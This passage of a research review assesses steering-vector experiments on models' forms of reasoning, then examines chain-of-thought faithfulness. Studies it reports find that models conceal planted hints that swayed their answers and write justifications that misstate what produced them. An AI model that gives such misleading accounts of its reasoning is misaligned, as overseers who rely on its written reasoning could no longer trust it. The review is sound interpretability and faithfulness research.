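Steering also changed the wording of Llama 3.1 8B's responses on one of the benchmarks. The model used 16.7% fewer verbs such as "think", "know" and "assume", and 4.8% more logical connectives, with "so" up by 18.3% and "since" by 7.0%. Responses that had been correct without steering grew by about two steps on average, while those that had been wrong shrank by nearly ten. In one wrong response, the unsteered model kept repeating that it could not conclude anything about a creature named Polly. The steered model wrote that Polly was a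 shumpus and shumpuses are not snowy, so Polly was not snowy. It then stopped, having reached the right answer.

A reader would probably find the second text clearer. The gain in accuracy also suggests that more than the wording changed, since adding "so" to a bad argument wouldn't correct it. But the two versions of each proof share subject matter as well as logic, and the alignment seems to have captured both. Names and concepts had the largest share of their activations in the slice, while negations and words such as "every" had less. Fang and colleagues judged reasoning mainly by its final answers and left the faithfulness of the steps to future work.

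### Autoencoder features and edited descriptions

Researchers can also get directions from a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each state as a weighted sum of learned feature directions: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … They then add one of these directions, say d₁, in place of v. This method doesn't need labelled pairs, but someone still has to work out what each feature represents, and Ma and colleagues found that a few words can easily activate a supposed reasoning feature.

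Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used autoencoders to sort sentences from reasoning models into kinds of step, and found that 10 to 20 kinds covered them reasonably well. For each kind, they trained a vector that made a base model more likely to write the sentence that a reasoning model had written at that point. They then used a reasoning model to choose which vector to apply and when, based on the base model's text so far. Steering only 12% of tokens closed up to 91% of the accuracy gap between base and reasoning models on two maths benchmarks. The result varied a good deal, however. On school maths problems, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 38% to 63%, while its reasoning counterpart scored 83%. Part of the improvement was also due to the reasoning model that chose when to steer.

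Vitenko's method, VERS, makes a steering vector by editing English descriptions of a model's activations. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one describes an activation in English and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. Vitenko took 35 points in a single chain of thought where the model was about to doubt itself. The description at each point ended with a prediction of what would come next, and Vitenko replaced it with a prediction of an ordinary next step, such as "Therefore, the total is calculated as follows." For each point, Vitenko rebuilt activations from the edited and original descriptions and subtracted the second from the first. The average of the 35 differences became the steering vector.

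Single edits had roughly the effect their wording suggested. Before ordinary paragraphs, an edit that predicted doubt raised the share of next paragraphs opening with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. Before paragraphs starting with "Wait", an edit that predicted a next step lowered that share from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%.

Adding the averaged vector at paragraph breaks cut the text that a small Qwen3 model generated on school maths problems by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in models of every size. Vitenko suggests that models need more of their checks on harder problems, and the vector did not distinguish useful checks from pointless ones.

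Vitenko didn't test whether the descriptions in VERS were necessary, so it is unclear whether VERS lets people steer a model by writing down the reasoning they want. Rebuilding activations from two stock sentences might have worked as well. The autoencoder also recovered only about 30% of the variation in activations from chains of thought, compared with 63% for web pages and chats.

### How reliable are steering vectors?

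The same steering method can work well for one behaviour and fail for another. In Llama 2 13B, Panickssery and colleagues raised the average probability of answers that accepted correction from 57% to 83%. Adding their vector for flattery, which was meant to make flattering answers more likely, slightly lowered their probability, from 63% to 60%.

A steering vector can also fail on individual examples of a behaviour that it steers successfully on average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours and attitudes and tested each on 500 multiple-choice questions. On about a third of the questions, steering made the intended answer less likely. The proportion ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

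How well a steering vector works depends largely on whether the differences within the pairs point in similar directions. Suppose a vector is the average of the differences from two pairs. If both differences are (1.0, −0.5), the average is also (1.0, −0.5) and matches both pairs exactly. If one difference is (4.0, −1.0) and the other is (−2.0, 0.0), the average is still (1.0, −0.5), but it points the wrong way for the second pair. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better for behaviours whose differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the states with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the vector.

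They tested only Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and only on choices between two answers, so their percentages may not carry over to long chains of thought. But researchers who steer the form of reasoning could easily run the same check on their own pairs before generating any text. They should also report how many responses moved away from the wanted form, because average compliance can rise even when some responses do.

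Success also depends on which activations go into the vector. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied only these activations and kept the intervention method the same. They steered three models to mention certain things, adopt a style, refuse requests or talk nonsense. Vectors from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over all the tokens of finished answers that displayed it.

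Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations for making steering vectors come from just before a behavior appears in the text. They tested this on simple tasks such as giving the opposite of "big". Activations from just before the answer "small" produced vectors that made the model give opposites for other words, while activations from text that already contained the answer worked much less well. Ward and colleagues' best vectors for backtracking also came from before the model backtracked.

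Even the activation just before an answer contains irrelevant information, such as the topic of the question and the words leading up to the answer. Ye and colleagues removed some of it by running the model on the same final question and opening words, without the instruction or examples that called for the behaviour, and subtracting the resulting activation. With simple averaging, this raised the success rate in Gemma 2 9B from 60% with ordinary contrasting examples to 86%. Both figures are for the best layer and strength tried in each case, so they probably overstate what a user would get from a single setting chosen in advance.

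None of these tasks involved choosing a form of inference, but the finding affects how to interpret experiments that do. If a vector built from finished abductive arguments fails to make a model reason abductively, the model may still have a usable direction for abduction, and researchers might find it in activations from just before the argument begins.

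## Can steering make a model reason deductively, inductively or abductively?

Tan and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to control which of the three forms of reasoning a model uses. They began with prompts, because steering is unnecessary if a model already reasons in the requested form.

### What models do with an unsuitable instruction

Tan and colleagues took questions from four datasets. FOLIO requires deduction, because the model has to decide whether a claim follows from a list of premises. A set of number sequences requires induction, because the model has to infer a rule to find the next number. αNLI requires abduction, because the model has to choose the more plausible of two guesses about what happened between the beginning and end of a short story. The fourth dataset, RECV, contains real claims from Wikipedia and Twitter, each of which human annotators had marked as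 needing deduction or abduction.

Eight models answered these questions: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, and a smaller and a larger model from each of the open Olmo, Qwen and Llama families. They answered each question under three instructions in turn, two of which always called for the wrong kind of reasoning. The deductive instruction told the model that it was a logician who should apply a general rule and derive "a logically certain conclusion". Under this instruction, a model might have to deduce what happened in the middle of a story, even though nothing in the story makes the answer certain.

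GPT-5.1 then read each response and named its main form of reasoning, with Gemini judging GPT-5.1's own responses. To check the judges, two people labelled 360 responses and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-5.1 agreed with these labels 89% of the time and Gemini 88%. Some agreement happens by luck, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. With three equally common forms, c is about 1/3, and 89% agreement gives (0.89 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.84. Tan and colleagues report 0.84 for GPT-5.1 and 0.83 for Gemini. That is good agreement, though it still means that the judges mislabelled about one response in nine.

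The models used the suitable form of reasoning against instructions in 43.5% of cases, obeyed an unsuitable instruction in 18.6%, and did neither in 5.7%. In nearly all of the remaining third or so, the instruction suited the question. When the instruction was unsuitable, the models used the suitable form about 65% of the time and obeyed about 28% of the time.

Llama 3.1 8B was the most compliant model, at 65%, and Olmo 3 7B the least, at 39%. A model that always used the suitable form, whatever the instructions, would score about 33%, so the instructions had hardly any effect on Olmo. Larger models weren't reliably more compliant, and Llama 3.3 70B complied less than Llama 3.1 8B. With its built-in thinking mode on, Qwen used the suitable form more often and complied less. If that holds for other reasoning models, prompts may be a weak way to choose their form of reasoning, which would increase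 the need for steering.

Tan and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict inside the models. They asked each open model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". For wrong answers, this averaged 0.57 after compliant responses and 0.48 after non-compliant ones; for right answers, it averaged 0.71 and 0.69. The team interpreted these gaps as evidence that models register an instruction even when they don't follow it. However, both gaps are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The compliant group also contains nearly all the cases where the instruction suited the question, and models may just be more confident when a prompt makes sense.

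### Steering toward compliance

Tan and colleagues chose Olmo 3 7B for their main steering experiment because it was the least compliant model. They applied contrastive activation addition at layers 14 to 17, using the judge's labels to identify compliant responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same question under the same instruction, and were either both right or both wrong, so the vector can't just represent a dataset's subject matter or the difference between success and failure.

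The resulting vector steers the model towards following the instruction, not towards deduction or abduction in particular, so the prompt still has to name the form. Without an instruction, adding the vector would not favor one form over another. The experiment therefore tests whether steering can strengthen a prompt, which is less than condition 1 seems to imply.

Steering did strengthen the effect of the prompt. On αNLI, compliance rose as the researchers increased the steering strength, most clearly when the prompt called for deduction or induction instead of the abduction that suits the stories. The largest reported gain is 29%. The αNLI test set has only 100 questions, so chance alone can move a percentage by up to ten points. A steady rise across several strengths is harder to attribute to chance than any single result.

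The side effects varied with the instruction. Under the abductive instruction, accuracy fell as steering strength increased. The researchers read some of these responses and found that the model had started neglecting the rest of the task, for example by leaving out the required tags around its final answer. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from formatting errors. Under the deductive and inductive instructions, accuracy first fell and then rose to a peak.

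That rise is less encouraging than it sounds because the unsteered scores were low. Olmo got 57% of the αNLI questions right under the abductive instruction, 48% under the inductive one and 25% under the deductive one. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%. Under the deductive instruction, Olmo probably often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because neither option follows with certainty. Steering could raise such a low score considerably without improving the reasoning.

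Subtracting the vector raised accuracy under all three instructions and made the model more likely to answer directly, with no reasoning. Tan and colleagues suggest that this reduces the conflict between the instruction and the question. But Olmo may simply do better on these questions when it writes less. When they asked it for a direct answer, it scored 60% on αNLI, more than under any of the reasoning instructions.

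Part of the vector may represent whether the model writes out its reasoning. Subtracting the vector under a deductive instruction produced less reasoning of any kind, but it should have produced more abduction if the vector captured only the difference between reasoning that follows the instruction and reasoning that doesn't. A direct answer can't comply with an instruction to reason deductively, so steering the model toward writing out its reasoning would raise compliance even if the model never switched from one form of reasoning to another. Counting how many of the newly compliant responses were abductive before steering, and how many were direct answers, would show how much of the gain came from each.

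Tan and colleagues repeated the steering on FOLIO and with Llama 3.1 8B, and acknowledge that it visibly lowers the quality of the text. They report no comparison with random vectors of the same length. The reversal partly makes up for this because it shows that the direction matters. But Ward and colleagues found that even random noise made a model write "wait" more often, so a random baseline would be useful here too.

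### A change of inference or a change of wording?

The Missoula response is relevant to condition 2 because the model repeated the instruction's abductive vocabulary while reasoning deductively, which Tan and colleagues call lexical mirroring. The judge, GPT-5.1, correctly classified the response as deductive, so the abductive wording did not cause a misclassification in at least this case.

Mirroring could still affect the steering experiment. If compliant responses repeat the instruction's vocabulary more than non-compliant ones do, the average difference between them includes that vocabulary, and adding the vector will produce more of it. The judge's error rate on ordinary responses may therefore not apply to steered ones. To check, someone could rewrite the steered responses in neutral words, without "hypothesis" or "logically certain", and have the judge label them again. Any gain in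 compliance that remained wouldn't be due to vocabulary.

Even a judge that never made mistakes would see only the text, so it could identify the argument on the page as deductive but not tell whether the deduction led to the answer. Tan and colleagues' accuracy figures for unsteered models suggest that the form of the text can differ from the reasoning that produces the answer. When Olmo 3 7B followed an instruction to reason abductively about an αNLI story, it was right 61% of the time. When the instruction demanded another, unsuitable form, it was right 32% of the time, whether it obeyed or reasoned abductively anyway. For this model on this dataset, the instruction made a large difference to accuracy, but the form of the text made none once the instruction was unsuitable. Tan and colleagues demonstrated steering on the same model and dataset.

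Gemini 3 Flash shows a similar pattern on number sequences. Its accuracy was 89% when it used induction as instructed, 90% when it used induction despite being told to reason another way, and 90% when it reasoned another way as instructed. Tan and colleagues suggest that Gemini may get many of its answers from internal heuristics and write the reasoning to justify them. But on FOLIO, Gemini's accuracy fell from 88% to 42% when it followed an unsuitable instruction. So the written form may matter much more for some problems than for others.

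Probes read activations instead of text, but this may not avoid the problem. Tan and colleagues trained probes to predict which form the instruction had named, using activations averaged over the tokens of the question. The probes were nearly perfect, even for responses that went on to disobey. They conclude that models encode the instruction and then follow a competing tendency. The results support the claim that models encode the instruction, but that claim is modest, because a probe could succeed by detecting a trace of the word "deductive". The instructions use different words, and a transformer carries information from the instruction forward to the question that follows it. Training the probe on one wording of the instructions and testing it on another would rule out the simplest version of this explanation.

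Their probes for whether the model would comply were only moderately accurate. Compliance also depends heavily on whether the instruction suits the dataset, so a probe that picked up some information about both could predict compliance fairly well without detecting any decision by the model.

Ma and colleagues explain why methods for finding reasoning inside a model so often find vocabulary instead. Suppose every chain of thought in a collection contains "wait", but the reconsidering takes a different form in each. The word adds the same amount to the activations each time, along one direction, while the reconsidering is spread thinly over many directions and varies from text to text. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every feature it uses, so it keeps the one strong, stable signal and drops the many weak ones. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, the share of the varying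 signal that the autoencoder keeps shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows.

Their result concerns sparse autoencoders, but averaging has a related weakness, because it keeps only what the examples have in common. Ma and colleagues also used a test that would suit steering vectors well. For features that survived the insertion of a few stray words, they had Gemini 3 Pro rephrase the reasoning that most strongly activated each feature, without changing its meaning. They always found rewrites that no longer activated the feature. They also always found passages that activated it without containing any reasoning, often with stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

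### When each form comes from one dataset

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, they conclude that a model's activations don't represent the three forms separately. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets and labelled each dataset with one form of reasoning: LogiQA (exam-style logic) as deductive, ARC-Challenge (school science) as inductive, and αNLI as abductive. They used the same prompt for every question, and it didn't mention any form of reasoning.

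A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the label with 100% accuracy, but this doesn't prove that the model has three distinct ways of reasoning. The dataset and the label always went together, so a second probe could identify the source dataset with 100% accuracy too. Both probes could have used differences between the questions, which vary in vocabulary and length, and the αNLI questions have two options where the others have four. The activations also came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so they could reflect the question and at most a plan for answering it.

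To separate format from reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict each activation from its dataset, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and retrained the probe on what was left. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the result was inevitable. Suppose that, along some direction, the activations average 3 for the deductive questions, 1 for the inductive ones and −1 for the abductive ones. Given a question's dataset, the regression predicts 3, 1 or −1, and subtracting that prediction leaves an average of 0 in all three groups. The probe can only use differences between the groups' averages, and now there are none. This would happen whether the original differences came from format,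 reasoning or both.

Removing the identity of the dataset also removes the label for the form. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard genuine signal, and propose repeating it but removing only the number of options and the response length. That would be fairer, but it would leave differences in vocabulary, which they found were enough to separate LogiQA from ARC almost perfectly. These data can't settle the issue, because that requires different forms of reasoning about the same questions, such as the pairs Tan and colleagues collected.

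The criticism of earlier probing studies is still valid. If researchers take deductive examples from one dataset and abductive examples from another, they will find a direction that separates them, but they can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether that direction has anything to do with reasoning.

Sahoo and colleagues also tried to measure which form of reasoning the model's responses used. They wrote a short description of each form, converted the descriptions and responses into activations, and assigned each response the form whose description it most resembled. The assigned form matched the dataset's label 42.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the model reasons in much the same way whatever the task. With 750 responses, 42.5% is clearly above the 33.3% expected by chance, but far below what one would expect if the model adapted its reasoning to each task and the measurement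 were accurate.

The more likely explanation is the measurement. According to the judge that Tan and colleagues checked against people, most models used the form that suited the question most of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of cases even though two thirds of its instructions were to use a different form. Sahoo and colleagues report no such check for their descriptions. The labels are also doubtful, since a pupil can answer many school science questions by remembering a fact, and Sahoo and colleagues concede that ARC may involve a mixture of reasoning types.

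### Do targeted vectors beat random ones?

The steering experiment by Sahoo and colleagues avoids the circularity of their regression because it compares one intervention with another. They took the difference between the average activations for two of the forms of reasoning, added it at layer 32 while the model answered questions it had got wrong before, and counted how many answers became right. They then did the same with 20 random directions of equal strength. Adding the difference corrected 40.0% of the answers, and adding the random directions corrected 31.7% on average.

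Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this good if the targeted direction were no better than a random one, is estimated as (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) ≈ 0.286. By the usual standard of 0.05, this is no evidence that the choice of direction matters.

However, this is only weak evidence that the direction doesn't matter. The experiment used at most 15 questions. With 15, the targeted vector corrected six and the average random vector corrected just under five. A vector with a real but moderate advantage could easily have failed this test. The p-value also concerns accuracy, whereas condition 1 concerns form. Sahoo and colleagues say only that targeted and random steering had comparable effects on form.

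Two features of the design also made a null result more likely. First, the vector was a difference between datasets, so it may have represented the contrast between exam questions and short stories more than the contrast between deduction and abduction. Second, the researchers used the largest strength at which the text stayed coherent on a handful of practice questions. When they added two vectors at once at that strength, the output collapsed every time, whether the vectors were targeted or random. A single vector may therefore have been close to disrupting the model whatever its direction, which would hide most differences between directions.

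The most useful result in the experiment may be that random interference corrected 31.7% of the wrong answers, presumably because any disturbance makes the model try again by a slightly different route. Without this control, a researcher who steered the same questions with a carefully built vector could have reported a correction rate of 40%, which would have looked impressive.

Other experiments do find that the direction matters, but for how well the model solves logic problems rather than for which of the three forms it uses. The logical directions that Fang and colleagues found beat random ones on logic problems but left accuracy on a test of everyday common sense almost unchanged, at 65.0% compared with 65.2%, so the gain seems specific to logic. Even without steering, correct chains of thought tended to lie further along these directions than incorrect ones. At the best layers, a randomly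 chosen correct chain would lie further along them than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 65% of the time.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes steering a feature associated with surprise in conversation. Turning the feature up made a model challenge its earlier approach and propose other ideas, while turning it down made the model write flat, declarative reasoning. As a control, the researchers compared steering random conversational features with steering random features of other kinds, and the conversational ones improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points more. This concerns form in the looser sense, but the control is a good one because it tests a whole class of features, so the effect is harder to explain by a lucky choice of one direction.

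Steering with features chosen for how strongly they respond to reasoning does not always help, though. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B separately with each of the three features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text. On competition maths problems, accuracy was 26.7% without steering, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features. On a set of hard science questions, all three lowered accuracy, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%.

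### Vectors that share knowledge across the three forms

Wang and Lei found that their three vectors were nearly independent and inferred that models represent deduction, induction and abduction separately, unlike people, who seem to use common abilities for all three. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so near-independence is what we should expect by default. Each vector also came from a different dataset, so the objection that Sahoo and colleagues raise could apply here too.

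The vectors mixed the form of reasoning with other properties of the model's answers. To make the deductive vector, Wang and Lei gave the model each problem twice, once with instructions to reason deductively and a list of standard argument forms, and once with only a request for a verdict. They kept the problems that the model got right with the deductive prompt and wrong with the other. The vector could therefore represent using deduction, answering correctly, or writing in the style that the deductive prompt encouraged.

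They then asked whether the vectors would work better if they had more in common. They trained the three probes again, together, to minimise

L = (classification error) − λ₁ · (similarity between the vectors) + λ₂ · (part of each vector outside its own subspace).

The second term favors vectors that point in similar directions. On its own, it could make all three vectors identical. The third term prevents this by keeping each vector close to a set of autoencoder features that were more active when the model succeeded at the corresponding kind of problem. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two terms.

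For Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and Lei report these scores, first for the model's single most likely response and then averaged over five sampled responses:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single response, unsteered | 48.95 | 26.36 | 32.27 |
| Single response, separate vectors | 55.22 | 27.13 | 39.19 |
| Single response, shared knowledge | 56.46 | 27.55 | 40.95 |
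| Five samples, unsteered | 47.45 | 24.25 | 39.01 |
| Five samples, separate vectors | 49.90 | 24.48 | 39.10 |
| Five samples, shared knowledge | 51.36 | 24.78 | 42.07 |

Sharing helped in every column, but not by much. With five samples, the separate vector for abduction raised accuracy only from 39.01% to 39.10%, while the shared version raised it to 42.07%. The induction scores measure how closely the wording of the model's rule matches a reference rule, rather than accuracy, so a change of phrasing alone could change them.

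The abduction scores are also oddly low, given that each question offers two hypotheses and guessing would score 50%. Unfinished responses don't explain this, because Wang and Lei left out those that never reached an answer. The same model scored 63 to 67% on the same kind of question in experiments by Tan and colleagues. A problem with the prompts or the scoring must have lowered Llama's scores, and steering may have partly corrected for it without improving abduction. The results for Gemma 2 9B are easier to trust because its scores were above chance. The separate vector raised its accuracy on abduction from 54.7% to 55.7%, and the shared version raised it to 58.2%.

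Wang and Lei didn't measure whether steering changed the form of the responses, and they compared their vectors with unsteered runs and with each other, but not with random vectors, so their results give no direct evidence on condition 1. If anything, the results suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a vector controls form. The vectors raised accuracy more when they became less specific to one kind of reasoning, and all three shared versions also raised accuracy on school maths problems, from 76% to between 78% and 79%. A vector that helps with everything is useful for getting more correct answers, but switching a model from deduction to abduction requires a more specific one.

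### How far steering meets the first two conditions

Condition 1, that steering must set the form, has some support. Tan and colleagues steered a model that often failed to follow instructions about form, and it then followed them more often. They used well-matched pairs and a judge whose ratings agreed with people's. But the prompt still specified the form, part of the gain may have come from replacing direct answers with written reasoning, and nobody has compared their vector with random ones. The negative result from Sahoo and colleagues doesn't refute theirs, because it comes from a handful of questions and a vector that mixes differences in form with differences between datasets. The evidence suggests that steering can make an instruction about form more effective in small open models. Nobody has tested whether it can select a form without an instruction.

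The best evidence for condition 2, that steering must change the inference and not only its wording, comes from experiments where wording can't explain the result. Valentino and colleagues used steering to make models better at saying whether a syllogism is valid. The models only had to give a verdict, so a vector that merely made them say "therefore" more often would not have helped. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that steered models judged syllogisms better than models that wrote out a chain of thought, which scored 12 to 64% lower, and about as well as retrained models in two of the model families. So steering can change how a model reaches an answer, but these experiments improved one form of reasoning and didn't replace it with another.

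No experiment has yet shown that steering can switch a model's inference from one form to another. The most informative test would use problems on which different forms of reasoning lead to different answers. Suppose a museum's website says that it closes on public holidays, but a visitor's diary records that it was open on the previous six. Asked about last Monday, a public holiday, someone deducing from the rule would conclude that the museum was closed, while someone generalising from the diary would conclude that it was open. Suppose also that the model answers "open" without steering. If steering toward deduction changed only the wording, the model would still answer "open" but use "therefore" more often. If steering changed the inference, the answer would switch to "closed". It should then switch back when the researcher removes the website's rule from the problem, and steering with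 random vectors of the same strength shouldn't have the same effect.

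## Does a chain of thought report what produced the answer?

Even if steering switched a model from one form of inference to another, the new chain of thought might not report what produced the answer. Condition 3 concerns this problem, and most of the relevant experiments used unsteered models. Researchers can't read the cause of an answer directly from a model's computations, so they look for specific mismatches between the cause and the written reasoning. They plant a cue and see whether the model mentions it, edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or try to predict the answer from activations before the model has written any reasoning. Each test can catch some unfaithful reasoning, but none can prove that a chain of thought is faithful.

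### Planting a cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues worded prompts to push models toward particular answers. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović recount in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) that the models gave plausible explanations that didn't mention this influence. The user's remark in the museum example is a cue of this kind, and comparing the answers with and without it suggests whether it affected them.

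Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models similar hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The models revealed that they had used a hint in less than 20% of samples, according to the summary in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026).

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, got a similar result with three small Llama and Gemma models. They hinted at a wrong or randomly chosen answer by writing that a Stanford professor favoured it, by putting it in the prompt's metadata, or by marking it with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its chain of thought didn't mention the hint at least 80% of the time, and almost never mentioned the metadata or the squares. These figures rely on another model to judge whether the hint was mentioned, and it judged poorly. Only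 36% of the mentions it reported were correct, and it found only 31% of the mentions that the researchers identified themselves.

Chance can also make a hint look more influential than it was, because a model may give a different answer when asked again. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, 2026) gave small models hints at the right answers to maths problems the models had got wrong. They kept the cases where the model then gave the right answer without mentioning the hint. When they asked these questions again without the hint, the models solved 59% of them. Zaman and Srivastava avoided this problem in their main test by always taking the model's most likely next token.

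A model that mentions a planted cue may still leave out everything else that influenced it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that cue tests plant one known cue and measure one behaviour chosen in advance. Its method, run on a small Qwen3 model, found natural cases where the chain of thought gave no false reason but omitted so much that nobody could have predicted the model's choice from it.

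### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint may only be incomplete, as any readable text is, rather than unfaithful. They support this with two experiments.

In the first, they sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 responses from the Gemma model but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness arises because a single response has limited room.

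But a model that mentions the hint only 10% of the time would also get a high score, because the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent responses would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. People usually read one response, which would leave out the hint nine times in ten. The chance of at least one mention also barely rose for the metadata and the black squares, so even on this measure the models hardly ever mentioned those hints.

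The second experiment asks whether a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint still passes on its influence. Let x be the plain question and c the reasoning it leads to, and let xₕ and cₕ be the versions with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

Suppose the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.2 when it is given the plain museum question and the reasoning it wrote for that question. Adding the user's remark but keeping the same reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, a direct effect of 0.3. If the question is instead left plain but the reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the remark, the probability is 0.6, an indirect effect of 0.4. For the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found positive indirect effects for all three models on all three sets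 of questions.

So these texts helped to determine the model's answers. But a text can pass on an influence without reporting it. If the user's remark leads the model to invent a rule about holidays, and the rule then leads it to answer "closed", the text helped to produce the answer without showing where the rule came from.

Their objection does show that one omission doesn't make the rest of a text false. In the museum example, the chain of thought might be faithful about how the model got from the rule to the answer, but not about why it chose the rule.

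### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", which can't both have the answer "no". When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" and gave as the reason that they lie in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" again, but it left out the hemispheres and wrote that such a comparison means little between continents. Across 200 responses to each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

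They put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, with ten responses per question. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions leaned toward "yes" or "no", and it did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.42%. Reasoning models did much better, with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the strict criteria will have missed milder cases.

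Differences in recall could explain many of the unfaithful pairs. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and each chain of thought would then accurately report what the model recalled that time. For the typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs involved only changed facts, such as two release dates for the same film. But differences in recall can't explain a further 18%, in which the model cited the same facts both times and switched its argument, as Gemini did.

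Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are better for rejecting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. An auditor learns much more from finding a contradiction, which is a reason to distrust the answer, than from finding none.

### Editing or removing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them, replaced them with filler, and inserted mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same despite all these changes, the model didn't need the text to reach it.

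Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. They counted more agreement as less faithfulness. In one family of models, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model was the most faithful by this measure.

Bentham and colleagues found similar trends in other models but doubted what the measure captured. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer with or without a chain of thought, so it looks unfaithful when it is only incompetent. They corrected for this by dividing how often the two answers matched by how often the model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score rose with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, so the measure may largely be scoring models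 as unfaithful for knowing the answer.

A model can also write down the real reason for its answer when it didn't need to write it down to reach that answer. If it has learned that the museum closes on public holidays, it can use that rule to answer immediately and then state it. Deleting the written rule wouldn't change the answer, even though the model relied on the rule to produce it.

Angdembay and colleagues checked such tests against an existing benchmark in which people had labelled about 1,300 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. One standard measure is the average change in the probability of the answer when each step is removed in turn. If the probability is 0.9 with the full text, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 after removing each of three steps, the score is (0 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.3. A higher score should mean a more faithful text, because the answer depends more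 on the text.

The measure tended to score unfaithful texts higher than faithful ones. It put a randomly chosen pair, one faithful and one unfaithful, in the right order only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among correct answers, faithful texts averaged 0.23 and unfaithful ones 0.41. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve a problem fills in a missing step, whereas a model justifying an answer it couldn't have reached needs every step of the justification.

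They also found that people labelled 45% of the texts behind wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those behind right answers, so calling the text behind every wrong answer unfaithful worked at least as well as any of the automatic measures. Among wrong answers alone, none of these measures did detectably better than chance at telling faithful texts from unfaithful ones. A prompted GPT-4o-mini did better, ordering pairs correctly 83% of the time among right answers and 68% among wrong ones.

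As Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge, the people who labelled the texts could probably see which answers were wrong. Bad reasoning may therefore have looked unfaithful to them. Either way, this matters for steering, which often changes accuracy. If a steered model makes more mistakes, its texts will probably score as less faithful even if they describe its reasoning just as accurately. Researchers should compare steered and unsteered texts separately for right and wrong answers.

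A change in the final answer is also a crude sign of whether a model used an edited step. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) inserted flawed steps into a small Qwen3 model's reasoning about whether requests were safe, and tracked its activations along a direction for safety. The disturbance lasted for several steps when the model's answers depended on its reasoning, but soon faded when they didn't. The study covers only one model and one topic, but tracking activations offers a way to check that an edit had the effect that the answer suggests.

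### Reading the answer before the reasoning

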